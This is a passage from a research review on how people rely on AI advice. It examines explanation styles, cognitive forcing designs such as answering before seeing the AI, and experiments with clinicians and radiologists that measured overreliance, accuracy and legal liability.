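Later experiments do not support a general rule that examples are better. In *Effects of AI and Logic-Style Explanations on Users' Decisions*, Cau, Hauptmann and colleagues (2023) asked 659 people to identify handwritten digits and 665 to judge whether reviews were positive or negative. Inductive explanations were the most persuasive in both tasks, even when the AI was wrong, and led to overreliance. In *Supporting High-Uncertainty Decisions through AI and Logic-Style Explanations* (2023), the same team tested 184 novices on a simulated stock-trading platform. When the AI was highly confident, people made better decisions with deductive or abductive explanations (abductive reasoning goes from incomplete observations to the most likely cause) than with inductive ones.

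Chen and colleagues, however, found a clear advantage for examples. Their participants were right 71% of the time on both tasks with examples, compared with 61% and 64% with feature-based explanations. They had scored 61% and 60% alone, and the AI was right on 62.5% of the questions, so people with examples achieved complementary performance.

Differences in the examples probably explain some of this disagreement. Chen and colleagues showed participants the two most similar past cases, each with the AI's answer and the correct one. If the AI had been wrong on both, participants had good reason to distrust it on the new case, even if they knew little about salaries. The example plates in the food experiment didn't show the AI's past mistakes, so people could catch an error only by noticing that the dishes were different.

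### Whether ratings predict performance

The case against relying on ratings is stronger than the case for examples. Participants in the study by Chen and colleagues did much better with examples, but eleven preferred feature-based explanations, ten preferred examples and five had no preference. Those who preferred the feature-based style often said it was easier to take in, yet seven of the eleven had performed better with examples. With only eight questions per style, individual scores are very noisy, so that count is suggestive at best, but the group as a whole plainly did not prefer the style that helped it.

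Ratings can also fail to distinguish useful explanations from empty ones. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, used an AI to teach two chess tactics. When participants chose a wrong move in practice, some learned why the recommended move was good, for example that it attacked the king and a rook at once. Others got an empty explanation, such as "This move is the most advantageous." On later puzzles without the AI, people who had seen useful explanations scored significantly higher on a combined measure of speed and mistakes than those who had seen empty ones. The two groups did not differ significantly in their ratings of satisfaction or of how well the AI had explained itself.

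This is work in progress, and the results need careful interpretation. The researchers discarded 163 of the 371 attempts at the test puzzles because they were unfinished, too slow or full of mistakes. Useful explanations did not do significantly better than no explanation. About 30 people rated each version, so the lack of a significant difference in satisfaction does not prove that people liked the versions equally.

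Preference and performance sometimes agree. In *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (2025), 30 participants preferred plain-language explanations to maps of important features and performed better with the plain-language ones. But they made the fewest consecutive mistakes with decision trees, the style they liked least.

Reviews of the field also reach mixed conclusions. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) concludes that people's impressions of explanations do not necessarily match the benefit they get from them. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a survey that found inconsistent results for trust, usability, understanding and performance. The survey attributes the inconsistency mainly to differences in how researchers ran their studies.

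In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) argue against relying on human judgment alone to validate explanations. They say a growing number of studies find "no correlation" between the trust that explanations inspire and how well the AI performs. The food experiments cannot support a claim that strong, because they compared average ratings and average accuracy for just two styles. Even a rating that tracked performance fairly well would sometimes put two designs in the wrong order. To estimate a correlation, researchers would need to test many designs or check whether the people who rated a style highly also decided well with it.

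Buçinca and colleagues concluded, more modestly, that researchers should use ratings to complement measures of performance, not replace them. An experiment they cite by Lakkaraju and Bastani also supports that caution. People in it trusted the same biased model almost ten times as much when they saw misleading explanations as when they saw truthful ones that revealed its bias. A developer choosing between those explanations by trust alone would have picked the misleading ones.

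## Asking people to answer, wait or request help before they see the AI

In most of the experiments described so far, the AI's recommendation appeared together with the question, so people could accept it without thinking first. Cognitive forcing designs withhold the advice at first. The main evidence for these designs is a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, where they reduced overreliance from 64% to 48% but did not change overall accuracy. The same experiment is the usual source for the claim that people dislike designs that make them think, although its figures support that claim less well than its abstract suggests.

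### Two forerunners

Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, tested answering first on Mechanical Turk. They asked 1,156 people to estimate the chance that a defendant released before trial would be rearrested or miss a court date, and 732 people to estimate the chance that a borrower would default. Each person made 40 predictions, and most had help from a risk score produced by a model that the researchers had trained on real cases. The researchers marked every prediction with a version of the Brier score,

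score = 1 − (prediction − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the bad event happened and 0 if it did not. A prediction of 50% always scores 0.75, and a completely confident prediction scores either 1 or 0.

People who made a prediction, then saw the risk score and could revise, did best in both settings. Their performance averaged 0.782 on defendants, compared with 0.774 for people who saw the score immediately and 0.750 for people who never saw it. On loans the averages were 0.813, 0.802 and 0.757. The advantage over seeing the score immediately was statistically significant in both settings but tiny (0.03 and 0.05 standard deviations). The model alone did better than all three groups, with 0.803 on defendants and 0.823 on loans.

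This does not show that answering first helps people catch errors. The model was better than its users, so anything that made people follow it more closely would have raised their scores, as with the fake hotel reviews. Groups whose predictions matched the model's more often tended to score higher. People who answered first did not rely on the model more when its predictions were better, and those who happened to see it perform well tended to rate it as less accurate.

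Much of the answer-first group's improvement also appeared before people saw the model's advice on a case. Their initial predictions averaged 0.772 on defendants and 0.799 on loans, well above the scores of people who never saw the model's predictions. Green and Chen suggest that seeing the model's predictions on earlier cases had trained people to make better ones, although later experiments designed to measure learning have been less encouraging. People who saw the model's prediction immediately may have learned just as much, but they never made a prediction without it, so there is no way to check.

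Another group learned the true outcome after every case, which made their predictions worse than those of people who saw only the risk score. They began to predict 0% or 100% much more often, as if they were guessing what would happen instead of estimating how likely it was. Feedback may have helped in the experiments that Berger and colleagues pooled, but evidently it does not always.

Park, Barber and colleagues (2019) studied waiting in *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users' Assessments of the Algorithm's Accuracy*. They argued that a quick response is right for a word processor but perhaps not for an algorithm that advises on parole. Park's master's thesis, *Re-examining the role of time in human-algorithm interaction* (2020), gave a fuller account. When algorithms responded slowly on simple visual recognition tasks, people followed good ones more and bad ones "somewhat less". Participants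 said in interviews that they had often used the wait to think about the task and compare their own way of estimating with the algorithm's.

A delay can also reduce trust in the AI, as Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans (2020) reported in *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions*. They suggest that people think prediction is hard for humans but easy for algorithms, so people take slowness as a sign of care in a human forecaster but not in an algorithm.

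### The meal-substitution task

Buçinca and colleagues tested answering first, waiting and asking for advice in one experiment. Participants saw photographs of meals and had to make each meal lower in carbohydrates. They chose an ingredient to remove and then a replacement, from separate lists of about ten. The replacement had to be low in carbohydrates but similar in flavour. Every meal contained one ingredient with far more carbohydrates than the rest, which was the right one to remove, and a random guess would find it about 10% of the time.

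To judge the choice of replacement, the researchers scored each candidate by how much it reduced carbohydrates and how similar it was in flavour, and counted only the one with the best combined score as correct. They measured flavour similarity as the number of flavour molecules two ingredients share divided by the number found in either, which people can't work out by looking at a plate. People got both choices right only 17% of the time without the AI and about a third of the time with it. The choice of what to remove is a better test of whether they noticed the AI's mistakes, and the figures below refer to that choice unless they mention the replacement.

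Participants answered twelve scored questions with each of their two designs, and the simulated AI was right on nine of them. On the other three, it failed to recognise the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and recommended removing the second highest, which was a low-carbohydrate food. The explanation listed the ingredients the AI had recognised and four possible replacements, with estimates of how much each would reduce carbohydrates and how similar it would taste. Anyone who compared the list with the photograph could find the mistake. For example, if the plate held a large helping of rice but rice was not on the list, participants had good reason to doubt the advice.

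In one of the standard designs, people saw the advice and explanation together with the photograph. The other standard design also displayed the AI's confidence whenever it was unsure. The forcing designs used the same advice and explanation but changed when people saw them:

- In the answer-first design, people committed to both choices before they saw the advice. The researchers hoped that people who disagreed with the AI would be curious about why.
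- In the waiting design, people saw a message that the AI was processing the image, and the advice appeared after 30 seconds. This was supposed to give them time to form a view of their own and then check it against the explanation.
- In the on-request design, people saw the advice only if they pressed a button. The researchers expected people to pay more attention to an explanation they had asked for.

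In the no-AI baseline, people had only the photograph and the lists of ingredients.

### The same accuracy with different mistakes

| | No AI | Standard designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was right (implied) | 40% | 72% | 67% |
| Followed the AI's wrong advice | – | 64% | 48% |

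The paper does not give the third row, which follows approximately from the first two and the AI's 75% accuracy.

The researchers predicted that forcing would improve overall accuracy, and they acknowledge that it did not. People using the forcing designs did 19 points better when the AI was wrong and, on the implied figures, about five points worse when it was right. As with the invented designs A and B, the gain and the loss nearly cancelled out. People using either kind of design did better than people with no AI, but scored well below the 75% they could have reached by copying the AI.

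On the questions the AI got wrong, people with no AI did best, finding the right ingredient 49% of the time. They did slightly better on these questions than on the others, so these meals were not harder for people. With a standard design that showed the AI's wrong advice, people found the right ingredient 8% of the time, and cognitive forcing recovered a little under half of that loss. A design that reduces overreliance can therefore still leave people much less accurate than if they had never seen the bad advice.

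This casts some doubt on the idea that committing to an answer makes people less likely to give it up. In the answer-first design, people made their initial choice without the AI, so they presumably got about half of these questions right at first. If their final accuracy was close to the 27% average for forcing designs, many of them must have given up a correct answer after seeing a wrong one from the AI. This is a guess because the paper's tables pool the forcing designs, but participants in the study by Chen and colleagues also often gave up correct answers.

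The fall in overreliance from 64% to 48% is statistically significant (*p* = 0.003) but small in absolute terms. Of the three wrong recommendations per design, the average person followed about 1.4 with a forcing design and 1.9 with a standard one. The result also depends on which choices are counted. When the replacement is included, people followed wrong advice 26% of the time with forcing and 30% without, a difference that chance could easily explain. After wrong advice, they got both choices right more often with forcing (9% of the time) than without (3%).

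Some of the reduction may come from people not seeing the AI's advice, rather than from deeper thought. In the on-request design, a person who never presses the button has no advice to follow. The performance measures listed in the paper do not include how often people pressed it.

### Which forcing design worked best

The forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another on any measure of performance. The experiment therefore gives no reason to prefer having people answer first over a 30-second wait or a button to request help, though people sometimes cite it as evidence for answering first specifically.

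The study also doesn't show that the forcing designs are equally good. The researchers analysed 663 decisions made after wrong advice. Each person made three per design, so about 44 people used each of the five designs with an AI. With so few people and so few wrong recommendations each, the researchers could have detected only a large difference between two forcing designs. The comparison between forcing and standard designs has more statistical power because it pools several designs on each side.

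### Exclusions and unreported designs

The researchers recruited 260 people and excluded 49 who, in more than 55% of the questions, chose to remove an ingredient that was not on the plate. Those 49 scored zero on the task, so they were probably not trying, and excluding them was reasonable.

This rule may have been easier to pass with some designs than with others. The AI always recommended removing something that was on the plate, so a careless person who saw its advice immediately could copy it and stay in the study. A careless person who had no AI, or who never pressed the button, had to pick from a list that included several absent ingredients. The exclusions could therefore have removed more careless people from the no-AI and forcing designs, making the people left in them look more careful. Everyone used two designs, which would dilute any such effect. The paper doesn't break down the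 exclusions by design, so it is hard to tell how much this matters.

The paper also leaves out three designs, describing them only as exploratory. Each participant used two of the nine designs, and the researchers dropped another 12 people who had used only exploratory ones, leaving 199. Readers can't tell whether the missing designs were also attempts at forcing. If they were, and they failed, the reported average overstates how well forcing designs work. Researchers often leave exploratory work unpublished, though, so the omission may not matter.

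### Do people dislike designs that make them think?

Buçinca and colleagues write in their abstract that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. This has become one of the best-known findings about cognitive forcing.

The average ratings are much less dramatic. On five-point scales, trust in the AI averaged 3.72 for forcing designs and 3.91 for standard ones, and willingness to use the system frequently averaged 3.62 and 3.78. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the one for trust came close (the reported test statistic implies a *p*-value of about 0.09), so people may well trust the AI a little less with forcing. They found the task about equally difficult with both (2.84 and 2.86). Only the perceived complexity of the system clearly differed, at 2.95 for forcing designs and 2.64 for standard ones. People also wanted to use the forcing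 designs significantly more than they wanted to work without an AI (3.13).

Designs within each category did not differ significantly in their ratings or in how well people did with them. The experiment therefore cannot show that the most effective forcing design was the least popular, although the abstract's wording also implies a ranking of individual designs.

The evidence for the trade-off is mainly correlations between people's ratings and their performance. When the AI was wrong, people who trusted it less or liked the system less tended to do better, and those who found the task harder were more likely to identify the right ingredient. These correlations could appear even if every design were equally popular. People gave their ratings after answering the questions, and someone who had just caught the AI making mistakes had good reason to rate it lower. Low trust would then be a result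 of good judgment, not something designers have to accept to get it. The two kinds of design differed on only one rating, complexity, and the paper does not link that rating to better performance when the AI was wrong.

The results suggest that forcing made the system seem somewhat more complex and may have made it slightly less popular. But the experiment lasted about fifteen minutes, and a 30-second wait could become much more annoying over a working day.

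### Who benefited

Buçinca and colleagues concluded that forcing mainly helped the half of participants with higher Need for Cognition scores.

| | High scorers, standard | High scorers, forcing | Low scorers, standard | Low scorers, forcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 8% | 29% | 9% | 26% |
| Both choices right when the AI was wrong | 2% | 11% | 3% | 6% |
| Followed the AI's wrong advice | 77% | 57% | 50% | 37% |
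| Trust (1–5) | 3.89 | 3.56 | 3.93 | 3.93 |
| Would like to use frequently (1–5) | 3.75 | 3.44 | 3.73 | 3.86 |

Both groups improved significantly and by similar amounts, 21 points and 17 points, at choosing the ingredient to remove. The evidence for a difference comes from the other two measures of performance, on which high scorers improved significantly and low scorers did not. That contrast does not by itself show that the groups differed, because one result can be significant and another not when the two are nearly the same. The researchers tested each group separately and report no test of whether one benefited more than the other. Overreliance fell by 20 points among high scorers and 13 among low scorers, but each figure has a standard error of roughly seven or eight points, so the gap could easily be chance. An intervention-generated inequality is therefore possible, but the experiment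 does not establish one.

High scorers followed wrong advice more often than low scorers. This is surprising, because they were better at the task overall and people who enjoy thinking might be expected to check the AI's work. Low scorers were more likely to choose some other wrong ingredient (38% of the time with standard designs, compared with 16% for high scorers). Perhaps some of them were paying little attention to the AI or the plate, in which case their lower overreliance is not a sign of better judgment.

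Forcing significantly lowered high scorers' ratings of trust and preference but had no significant effect on low scorers' ratings. We would expect the opposite if people disliked forcing because thinking is unpleasant. High scorers may have resented being slowed down, or they may have noticed more of the AI's errors. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people who do not enjoy thinking might accept stricter forcing and benefit from it, but this idea still needs testing.

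### Answering first under time pressure

Swaroop, Buçinca, Gajos and colleagues (2023) tested the answer-first design again in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*. Participants acted as doctors to a series of sick aliens. They saw each alien's symptoms and a set of rules about which combinations of symptoms lead to other symptoms or call for a certain medicine, and had to choose what to prescribe. The best medicine earned one point, and a medicine that worked but treated fewer of the symptoms earned half a point. The AI recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time, a half-point one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time, for an average score of 0.70. Its explanation named an intermediate symptom that led to the recommendation, which participants could check against the rules.

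The researchers defined overreliance as giving the same answer as the AI when that answer was wrong or second-best. This definition is broader than the one in the meal experiment and includes some fairly harmless cases.

In the first experiment, 159 people worked through four five-minute shifts, with timers shown in alternate shifts. Without timers, overreliance averaged 37% when people answered before seeing the AI's advice and 51% when they saw the advice immediately. With timers, the averages were 42% and 56%. The paper does not report a significant difference between the two designs in either case. People who had been through a timed shift kept working quickly after the timers disappeared, which made it harder to compare timed and untimed shifts.

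The second experiment therefore assigned 316 people to work for 20 minutes, either with timers throughout or with none. Those with timers saw one countdown for the whole session and another recommending no more than 60 seconds per alien.

| | Average score | Seconds per alien | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No timers, immediate advice | 0.77 | 76 | 41% |
| No timers, answer first | 0.79 | 79 | 36% |
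| Timers, immediate advice | 0.74 | 41 | 59% |
| Timers, answer first | 0.76 | 55 | 44% |

Without timers, answering first made no significant difference on any measure. The researchers suggest that the puzzles already required deliberate reasoning, which left less for a forcing design to add. That makes sense, since an unfamiliar logic puzzle is hard to solve by instinct. The result does not rule out a benefit, though, because the five-point difference in overreliance is compatible with no effect and also, but only just, with an effect as large as the one in the meal experiment.

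With timers, answering first did reduce overreliance, from 59% to 44% (*p* = 0.04). Time pressure made people who got immediate advice rely on the AI much more, but had less effect on people who had to answer first. Average scores still did not differ significantly. The meal experiment, which used a very different task, showed the same main pattern of less acceptance of bad advice but no detectable gain in accuracy.

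At these speeds, a person would treat about 29 aliens in 20 minutes with immediate advice, earning roughly 22 points, and about 22 aliens when answering first, earning roughly 17 points. Swaroop and colleagues therefore judged immediate advice the better option under time pressure, despite the higher overreliance. In a real emergency room, the value of treating extra patients would have to be weighed against the harm done by each piece of bad advice that a doctor accepts, and half points for aliens provide no basis for that comparison.

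How people's time is divided may also matter. Swaroop and colleagues describe an experiment by Cao and colleagues that put time pressure on different stages of the answer-first design. People usually relied on the AI less when they had less time to revise their answer, but having less time for the initial answer had no consistent effect. People in a hurry may keep their first answer, which protects them from bad advice but also keeps them from using good advice. This concern has come up with clinicians too.

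Need for Cognition did not significantly predict who overrelied on the AI in the alien task. This is weak evidence for or against a link, because the questionnaire had only four items and the statistics look unreliable. The paper reports a correlation of −0.31 with a *p*-value of 0.10, but a correlation that strong in a sample of the stated size would have a *p*-value far below 0.01.

### Using forcing only some of the time

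Forcing takes time and may reduce goodwill, so Buçinca and colleagues proposed using it only where it is likely to improve the decision. Swaroop and colleagues found some support for this. People who followed a lot of bad advice in the first half of the session tended to do so again in the second, so a system could in principle identify them as they work. One group received a random mixture of immediate advice, answering first and no AI. In that group, the people who followed more bad advice scored 70% on hard questions under time pressure when they answered first and 55% when the advice came immediately. The others were about equally accurate on hard questions with both designs, and faster with immediate advice. This analysis was exploratory and covered a small part of the sample, and the experiment did not test a system that adapted to its users.

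Without timers, people in the mixed group overrelied on immediate advice significantly more than people who received it on every question. An earlier study by Noti and Chen found the same thing and called it a scarcity effect, because people seem to rely more on advice they get only occasionally. Forcing people to think on the difficult cases might therefore make them less careful with the advice they get immediately on the rest.

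## Doctors and radiologists: wrong AI advice and answering first

Most people in the experiments so far were online volunteers with no training in the task and little at stake. Doctors know far more and care about getting the answer right, but experiments with clinicians give only limited evidence that they catch more of an AI's mistakes. Many clinicians followed wrong advice, and heatmaps that should have exposed an AI's bias did little to stop them. Answering before seeing the AI's advice made veterinary radiologists follow it less, but apparently whether or not it was right.

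### Heatmaps and a biased AI

Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, ran a randomised online survey of 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each participant read the cases of nine patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors, reports that two cases came without AI advice, to establish a baseline, six came with an AI's predictions, and one came with advice from a hypothetical colleague.

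Some of the predictions came from a standard AI and others from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. All the clinicians saw the predictions, and 226 of them also saw a heatmap of the chest X-ray that marked the areas the AI had relied on. Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that the heatmaps for the biased models highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density. Clinicians who noticed this had good reason to ignore the prediction.

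Without the AI, 73% of the clinicians' judgments were correct. The table shows how many percentage points their accuracy rose or fell with each kind of advice.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard AI | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased AI | −11.3 | −9.1 |

A fall of 11.3 points is about one extra mistake for every three patients, mainly from clinicians diagnosing conditions the patients did not have. The heatmaps recovered 2.2 of those points, which was not a significant improvement. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the researchers had expected clinicians to notice the obviously misplaced highlights and stop relying on the AI.

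These results differ from those on the beer reviews, where highlighting seemed to make bad advice more persuasive. The heatmaps did no apparent harm, but they did little to help clinicians notice wrong advice. Clinicians may not have known how to read them, and the researchers acknowledge that other specialists might have understood them better. The survey also took place online, away from real patients.

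*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) describes another experiment in which heatmaps added little for specialists. Thirty-five neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans without an AI, then with its predictions, and then with predictions and heatmaps. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the predictions. Adding heatmaps raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not significant.

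### Written reasoning for radiologists

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. One group had no AI. The other radiologists saw one of three kinds of GPT-4 output: a short answer with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief justifications, or a step-by-step argument for a single diagnosis.

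Radiologists who saw step-by-step arguments were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those with no AI (*p* = 0.001) and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw short answers (*p* = 0.04). When the AI's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists followed it 30% of the time with a step-by-step argument and 25% to 31% of the time with a short answer, depending on whether the few words that came with the short answer were accurate. When the diagnosis was right, they followed it 91% to 94% of the time with an argument and 81% to 90% with a short answer. The arguments therefore seem to have made good advice more convincing without making bad advice easier to spot. These figures do not really support the researchers' conclusion that the reasoning helped radiologists find and correct the AI's errors.

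GPT-4's advice was also more accurate when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases right) than when it gave short answers (75%). A regression that adjusted for this difference still favoured the arguments (*p* = 0.016), but they no longer had a significant effect when the researchers kept only the cases that GPT-4 got right in every format or wrong in every format. Each format contained only four to seven wrong diagnoses, not always on the same cases, so none of these comparisons is very secure.

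The lists of five diagnoses did worst. Radiologists who saw them followed a wrong first suggestion 63% to 80% of the time, and were not significantly more accurate than those with no AI. This is surprising because doctors are taught to consider several diagnoses so that they don't settle on one too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a ready-made list looks complete and discourages people from thinking of anything not on it. If so, considering alternatives may help only when doctors think of the alternatives themselves. The radiologists found all three formats about equally helpful, so their ratings would not have shown which was best or worst.

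### Reading the X-ray before seeing the AI

People who are given an explanation can still accept the AI's advice before forming their own view. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested whether professionals do better if they have to answer before seeing the advice. Nineteen veterinary radiologists at the pet healthcare company Mars each examined 40 X-rays of dogs and reported which of 33 possible findings were present. Eleven saw the AI's verdicts together with the X-ray. The other eight recorded a provisional answer, then saw the verdicts and could revise it.

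The AI was a real system that Mars was considering using. It flagged a finding when its confidence was at least 60%. The researchers judged the AI's answers against the majority view of 10 to 13 other radiologists who had read the same images. They deliberately chose images on which those radiologists had disagreed, so some of the "wrong" answers are debatable. The accuracy figures in this table therefore cover only the findings on which experts tend to agree.

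| | AI shown immediately | Answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Reported a finding that the AI had flagged | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Wanted a second opinion on a finding the AI had not flagged | 11% | 6% |
| Images for which they found the AI useful | 36% | 17% |

Because a finding is either present or absent, the accuracy figures imply that overreliance was 38% with immediate advice and 34% with answering first, while underreliance was 4% and 6%, respectively. Fogliato and colleagues conclude that answering first reduced agreement with the AI whether or not it was right. Overall, agreement fell significantly, from 91% to 89% of all findings (*p* = 0.04). The evidence is weaker when right and wrong advice are considered separately. The four-point difference after wrong advice is no larger than its standard error,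 which is unsurprising with 19 people.

Comparing findings near the 60% threshold gives better evidence that the flags influenced people. A finding that the AI rates at 61% should look much like one it rates at 59%, but only the first gets a flag. Radiologists with immediate advice reported 20% of the findings just below the threshold and 48% of those just above it, a jump of 28 points. Those who answered first reported 25% and 40%. They had made nearly all of these decisions before seeing any flags, so their 15-point jump presumably reflects real differences between the findings. The 13-point difference between the two jumps is a reasonable estimate of the flags' effect.

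Immediate advice had little effect on how often radiologists reported findings that need urgent care. They reported 67% of flagged critical findings with immediate advice and 65% when they answered first, compared with 76% and 65% for less serious findings. The researchers suggest that people put more effort into the critical ones. They compared the two groups of findings only after seeing the main results, so the difference needs confirming.

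Radiologists who answered first almost never changed their minds. They revised 70 of 10,560 judgments, which was about 5% of the cases where they had disagreed with the AI. The volunteers in the meal experiment seem to have been much more willing to give up correct answers. Because the radiologists had already decided and rarely reconsidered, they were right to rate the AI as being of little use to them. The difference in usefulness ratings was not quite significant (*p* = 0.11), but it grew over the session, from less than 10 points on the first five images to 30 on the last five.

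The figures on second opinions point in the same direction. When radiologists saw a critical finding that the AI had not flagged, they wanted a second opinion 22% of the time if they got the AI's advice immediately and 9% if they answered first. Disagreeing with the AI seems to have made them more doubtful when they had not yet committed to an answer. But the estimates are very uncertain, and some radiologists never asked for a second opinion.

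### Independence and discernment

A person who follows the AI less often has become more independent. To become more discerning, they have to get better at telling which advice to follow. Lower overreliance can come from either, and some arithmetic helps to separate them. Suppose that someone stops following the AI on a randomly chosen share *d* of the questions and answers those alone. Then

gain in accuracy when the AI is wrong = *d* × their own accuracy on those questions

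loss in accuracy when the AI is right = *d* × their own error rate on those questions.

This person would avoid more of the AI's mistakes without being any better at recognizing them. A design improves discernment if, for a given loss, the gain is larger than these formulas predict.

The forcing designs in the 2021 meal experiment pass this test. They raised accuracy after wrong advice by 19 points. People with no AI got 49% of those questions right, so random independence would need a *d* of about 39% to produce the same gain. That would also have lowered accuracy by about 23 points when the AI was right, because people with no AI got 60% of those questions wrong. The actual drop was about five points. The volunteers therefore seemed to become more discerning, though from a low starting point, since with the standard designs they had done worse than someone who followed the AI at random.

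The veterinary radiologists show no such improvement. The study had no group without an AI, but those who answered first changed their answers so little that their final answers were practically unaided. If they had blindly followed the AI on 6% of the findings, their accuracy after wrong advice would have dropped from 66% to 62%, the same as the group that got immediate advice. Answering first seems to have protected the radiologists from bad advice mainly by leading them to ignore the AI.

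Whether answering first is worthwhile depends on how accurate the AI is. In the table, answering first lowers accuracy by two points when the AI is right and raises it by four when the AI is wrong, so it would raise overall accuracy only if the AI were right less than two thirds of the time. This AI was right 94% of the time across all findings and was more accurate than either group of radiologists. Independent judgments may still be valuable when several people read the same image, because readers who all follow one AI will tend to share its errors. In the study, radiologists who saw the advice immediately agreed with one another more than those who answered first.

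### Doctors who did change their answers

Physicians in a later trial were much more willing to revise. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) gave 70 American physicians up to six written cases in an hour and a version of GPT-4 they had instructed to act as a diagnostic partner. Some physicians saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. Others answered first, using conventional resources such as medical websites, and then submitted their answers to the AI, which gave its own analysis and compared the two. These physicians could then revise their answers.

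Two doctors graded every answer without knowing who had written it. Physicians who answered first averaged 75% before they saw the AI's analysis and 82% afterwards. Those who saw the AI's analysis first averaged 85%, and the AI alone averaged 87%. The three-point difference between the two groups of physicians was not significant (*p* = 0.22), but the trial could reliably detect only a difference of about ten points. On the final diagnosis and recommended next steps, which matter most to a patient, physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher than those who answered first (*p* = 0.026).

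Physicians who saw the AI first may have scored higher just because they followed a stronger AI more often, so this result doesn't show that seeing it first makes them more discerning. The trial does not report how often they followed the AI's mistakes. Its closest measure compares answers before and after the AI's second opinion. Scores on the diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%.

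Physicians who answered first also unexpectedly influenced the AI's suggestions. The researchers had instructed the AI to analyse each case independently, but it had access to the physician's answer. In a sample of 58 cases, its suggestions included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician had gone first, and 3% when the AI had. A physician may take this agreement as confirmation when the AI is partly repeating their own answer. The obvious remedy is to have the AI complete its analysis before it receives the physician's answer, even if the physician sees the analysis later.

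Unlike the veterinary radiologists, these physicians did not complain about answering first. About 95% of both groups said they would use the tool in their daily work. However, they had volunteered for a study of AI. The tool also offered a discussion of their reasoning, which may be more welcome than a red triangle next to a finding a doctor has already considered.

*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (2026) likewise found that harmful revisions were rare. Clinicians included the correct diagnosis in their top three 57.5% of the time with AI help and 37.2% without it. The AI alone did so 77.1% of the time, so clinicians must have passed up a lot of good advice. When an AI is this much better than its users, underreliance may prevent more correct diagnoses than overreliance does.

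### Does experience protect doctors?

Experience helps doctors resist wrong AI advice, but how much varies widely between studies. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The very experienced radiologists lost about 37 percentage points, nearly as much as the volunteers with standard designs in the meal experiment. The correct suggestions at the start may have made all the radiologists trust the tool more than they would have if they had already seen it fail.

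Very experienced readers fared better in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), which tested false alarms on brain scans. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of the scans as unremarkable without the AI, but only 23% when it had wrongly marked an aneurysm. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable in both cases. The study had only nine readers, and each percentage is based on 30 ratings, so this is weak evidence that experts are unaffected by false alarms.

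A hospital might therefore have trainees answer first and let senior doctors see the advice immediately. That seems sensible, but none of these experiments tested it. Trainees also know less than senior doctors, so when they follow their own judgment they will make more mistakes that the AI could have prevented.

### Liability

Doctors also have to consider how a court would view their decision. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes an experiment in which mock jurors read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that an AI had correctly flagged. Nearly 75% of the jurors thought the radiologist had failed in their duty of care when the radiologist read the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it. That fell to 53% when the radiologist read the scan both before and after seeing the AI's result. There were nearly 300 jurors, according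 to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*.

In both versions, the radiologist rejected correct advice and the patient suffered the same brain damage. Answering first could therefore protect doctors in court even where it does not help patients. The experiment changed the number of readings as well as the order, so jurors may have given the radiologist credit for looking twice.

The legal risk also gives doctors a reason to accept an AI's warnings. A radiologist who overrules a correct warning leaves a record that the AI was right, whereas accepting a false one may lead only to further tests. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), an earlier experiment found that the radiologist's defence was weaker when the AI had caught what the radiologist missed. Telling jurors about the AI's error rates made them more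 sympathetic to the radiologist. When the AI had also missed the bleed, half of the jurors sided with the patient, but only a third did if they knew how often the AI's all-clear results were wrong.

### Workload

Answering first did not clearly slow participants down in these studies. Veterinary radiologists averaged about 190 seconds per image in both groups, but individual times varied so much that a real difference could easily have gone undetected. Physicians in the trial by Everett and colleagues took 688 seconds per case when they answered first and 631 when the AI did, a difference that was not significant. After the researchers excluded six people who had not followed the instructions, the gap became significant and grew to 92 seconds, an extra 15% per case, which would matter in a busy clinic.

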